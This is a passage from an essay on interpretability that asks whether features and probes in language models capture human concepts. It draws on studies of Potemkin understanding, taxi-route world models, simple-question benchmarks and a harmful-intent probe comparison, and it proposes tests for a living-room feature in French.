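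The dictionary also helped the linear probe reach its near-perfect score. While preparing the data, the team noticed that a dictionary entry for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned to detect question marks too, much as the network in the tank story learned to detect morning light.

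### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Behavioural tests can reveal failures that no probe was designed to detect. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to classify examples, write new ones under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to complete a poem that used one.

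They named this failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors. Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Let f* be the correct way of applying a concept, and let F be the set of ways in which people actually apply it, including their misunderstandings. A set of questions S is a good exam if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define haikus and write them incorrectly, so asking for a definition exposes the mistake. Such an exam works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A language model may misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, and then a perfect score on the exam doesn't show how it will apply the concept elsewhere.

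The table gives error rates for concepts that a model had defined correctly. Classification and incoherence scores are doubled, so a score of 1 is what guessing would produce.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| All models tested | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

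The overall classification rate of 0.55 means 27.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. To measure incoherence, the researchers asked a model to produce an example or counterexample of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 2 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1 thus made about as many mistakes as GPT-4o, but its answers were almost always consistent with each other. This is what we would expect if it applied a stable but slightly wrong concept, whereas GPT-4o's answers suggest that it had no settled way of applying the concept. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model could also appear consistent by producing only textbook examples, which are easy to recognise, and still fail on the harder examples in the main test.

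These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For the psychology examples, experts judged which biases appeared in posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than human scores.

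The results matter for feature labels because passages that define or discuss a concept are easy to collect. A feature that is active whenever a model explains haikus may have no effect when the model writes a haiku. To attribute the concept to the feature, researchers also need to test the feature when the model classifies, writes and edits haikus.

### Forced detours and repeated questions

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The map implied by the models' directions contained streets that don't exist, even though the models nearly always proposed legal turns. Their performance also fell sharply when the researchers forced them to take detours. Models trained on random journeys coped with detours better than those trained on efficient routes.

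Every junction on a detour may be familiar, but its combination with the route taken to reach it and the destination is new. Someone with a map can plan again from any junction, whereas a model that has learned which turns usually follow which may be unable to. A probe that read the taxi's location accurately on ordinary journeys would not reveal this weakness, which lies in how the model combines locations into routes.

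Current models also fail on much simpler tasks, though less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. All five scored 100 per cent when one correct answer in several tries was enough, but they averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

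Independent errors alone would explain some of this fall. A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly would get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time, and so would a careless person. The lower score therefore doesn't show by itself that rewording a question changes how the model understands it. Showing that would require a model that repeatedly answers one variant correctly and another wrongly.

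The perfect scores on repeated tries make it unlikely that the best models lack the concepts involved. Across all models, 73 per cent of the mistakes involved visual perception. A model that miscounts the mugs may well have the concepts of a mug and of steam but misread the picture.

### Three diagnoses

A failure on an unusual input can mean that the model lacks the concept, that the method misses it, or that the model has a different concept that matches the expected one on ordinary inputs. The experiments above include examples of each. The models' own judgments got worse on unfamiliar statements, which suggests missing or fragile knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell's probes and the autoencoder for harmful intent were failures of the method. DeepSeek-R1's consistent mistakes suggest that it has a different concept.

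Image recognition models often use different concepts from people. Sharkey and colleagues cite models that recognised elephants by their skin texture more than their shape, and others that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. These models could be as accurate as people on typical photographs, but a picture of an elephant-shaped balloon, or of a fish in the sea, would reveal the difference.

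Smith and colleagues suggested several explanations for the harmful-intent results. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, the autoencoder might not have learned those concepts cleanly, or it might have missed some of them. In an online discussion, Sam Marks objected that the experiment couldn't show whether a dictionary was complete. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe limited to a few entries might not generalize to new data better than an ordinary probe.

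Another participant suggested that the model might have a feature for "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the datasets define it. If half the prompts fall under each concept, the correlation is 1 − 2d, where d is the share of prompts on which they disagree, so they disagree on one prompt in a hundred. An ordinary test set of 1,000 prompts would contain about ten such prompts, too few to attract attention. A test set of only such prompts would make the feature look useless, though it would still be an excellent guide to what the model does.

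This possibility matters more for some uses of the method than for others. Blocking harmful requests requires a classifier for the human concept, and the linear probe was clearly better at that. But anyone who wants to predict the model's behaviour needs to know about "schmarmful intent", even though no dataset has labels for it. The linear probe's success doesn't show which concept the model uses, because a probe can build the human concept from many directions that the model uses separately.

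### A living room in French

The living-room entry shows how researchers could tell the three diagnoses apart. It was active for living rooms in English but not in French. The model may have no concept of a living room when it reads French. It may have one that the dictionary represents with another entry or not at all. Or its concept may be of a room for receiving guests, which fits nearly every living room in its English training text but not every room in the French passages.

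The researchers would first ask the model in French about ordinary living rooms, such as what furniture to expect there. They would then ask about a family's sitting room that guests never enter. Finally, they would train a linear probe on English passages and shift the model's activity along the probe's direction while the model reads a neutral French passage about a house.

| Test in French | Model lacks the concept | Dictionary misses the concept | Model has the concept of a reception room |
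|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about ordinary living rooms | Answers no better than for an unspecified room | Correct answers | Correct answers |
| Questions about a private sitting room | Answers no better than for an unspecified room | Correct answers | Treats it as some other kind of room |
| Moving activity along the English direction | No relevant change | Sofas and televisions appear | Guests and refreshments appear |

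A faulty dictionary and a different concept predict the same results for ordinary living rooms, so the private sitting room is the case that distinguishes them. A formal reception room that nobody lives in would provide a check in the other direction. The intervention matters because the model could answer correctly using two unconnected sets of knowledge, one for each language. If only a direction trained on French passages changes the French output, the model may have two narrow concepts where a bilingual person has one.

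The dictionary is the most likely cause here. Larger dictionaries often split one entry into several, and splitting by language would be natural. A single entry can also respond to the same thing in several languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does. But Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison measured how well the entry classified sentences, which isn't enough to tell which column of the table applies.

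A passage with an unusual mixture of subjects may activate many features at once, and interference between them could complicate the result. The researchers would therefore need several passages of each kind. If the failures followed no pattern across these passages, interference or poor translation would explain them better than a different concept would.

### People misapply concepts too

People also make mistakes with unusual cases. They disagree about whether a galley is a kitchen, call whales fish, and misread badly spelled sentences, but nobody concludes that they lack the concepts. Requiring a model to be right about every unusual case would set a standard that no person meets.

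A small comparison supports part of this reply. *GestaltBench* (2026) uses images in which the viewer has to combine local details to see the whole. Seven people averaged only 66 per cent, and in one of the 12 image families the best model beat them by 88 per cent to 71. But the pattern of mistakes was different. People scored at least 37 per cent in every family, while each model scored below 10 per cent in at least six. On the same 60 questions, three models scored between 18 and 30 per cent, against 67 for two of the people. Seven participants are too few for precise figures, but the gap is large.

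Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about exams explains why the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. If a person passes a few well-chosen tests, we can rule out most of the mistakes that people make, so an occasional error on a strange case doesn't change what we expect elsewhere. We can't make the same inference about a model whose errors follow unfamiliar patterns. They made the test stricter by requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition, but this improved the models' later performance only modestly.

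Researchers cannot tell from the overall failure rate alone whether to keep an attribution. Suppose they test a feature labelled "kitchen" on 100 ordinary passages, where "kitchen" and "room with an oven" make the same predictions, and on 20 passages where they differ. If the feature responds correctly to all the ordinary passages and fits "kitchen" on 16 of the others, its overall accuracy is 97 per cent. If it fits "kitchen" on only four of the 20 and "room with an oven" on the other 16, its accuracy is still 87 per cent, which many researchers would report as a success. But "room with an oven" correctly predicts 116 of the 120 responses in that case, so the attribution should change. Researchers can keep an attribution despite a fair number of failures on the passages where the labels differ, provided no other label predicts the responses better.

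Other failures only limit where an attribution applies. If a feature tracks kitchens in clean text but not in badly misspelled text, the label is right for clean text. A model can have a concept and still make random errors that disappear on a second try, though these errors make it less reliable. Failures with new combinations are more serious, because a feature that works only in familiar settings may be part of a memorised association. On the published evidence, the entry in Gemma 2 9B detects English mentions of living rooms, but whether the model has the concept of a living room still needs to be tested.
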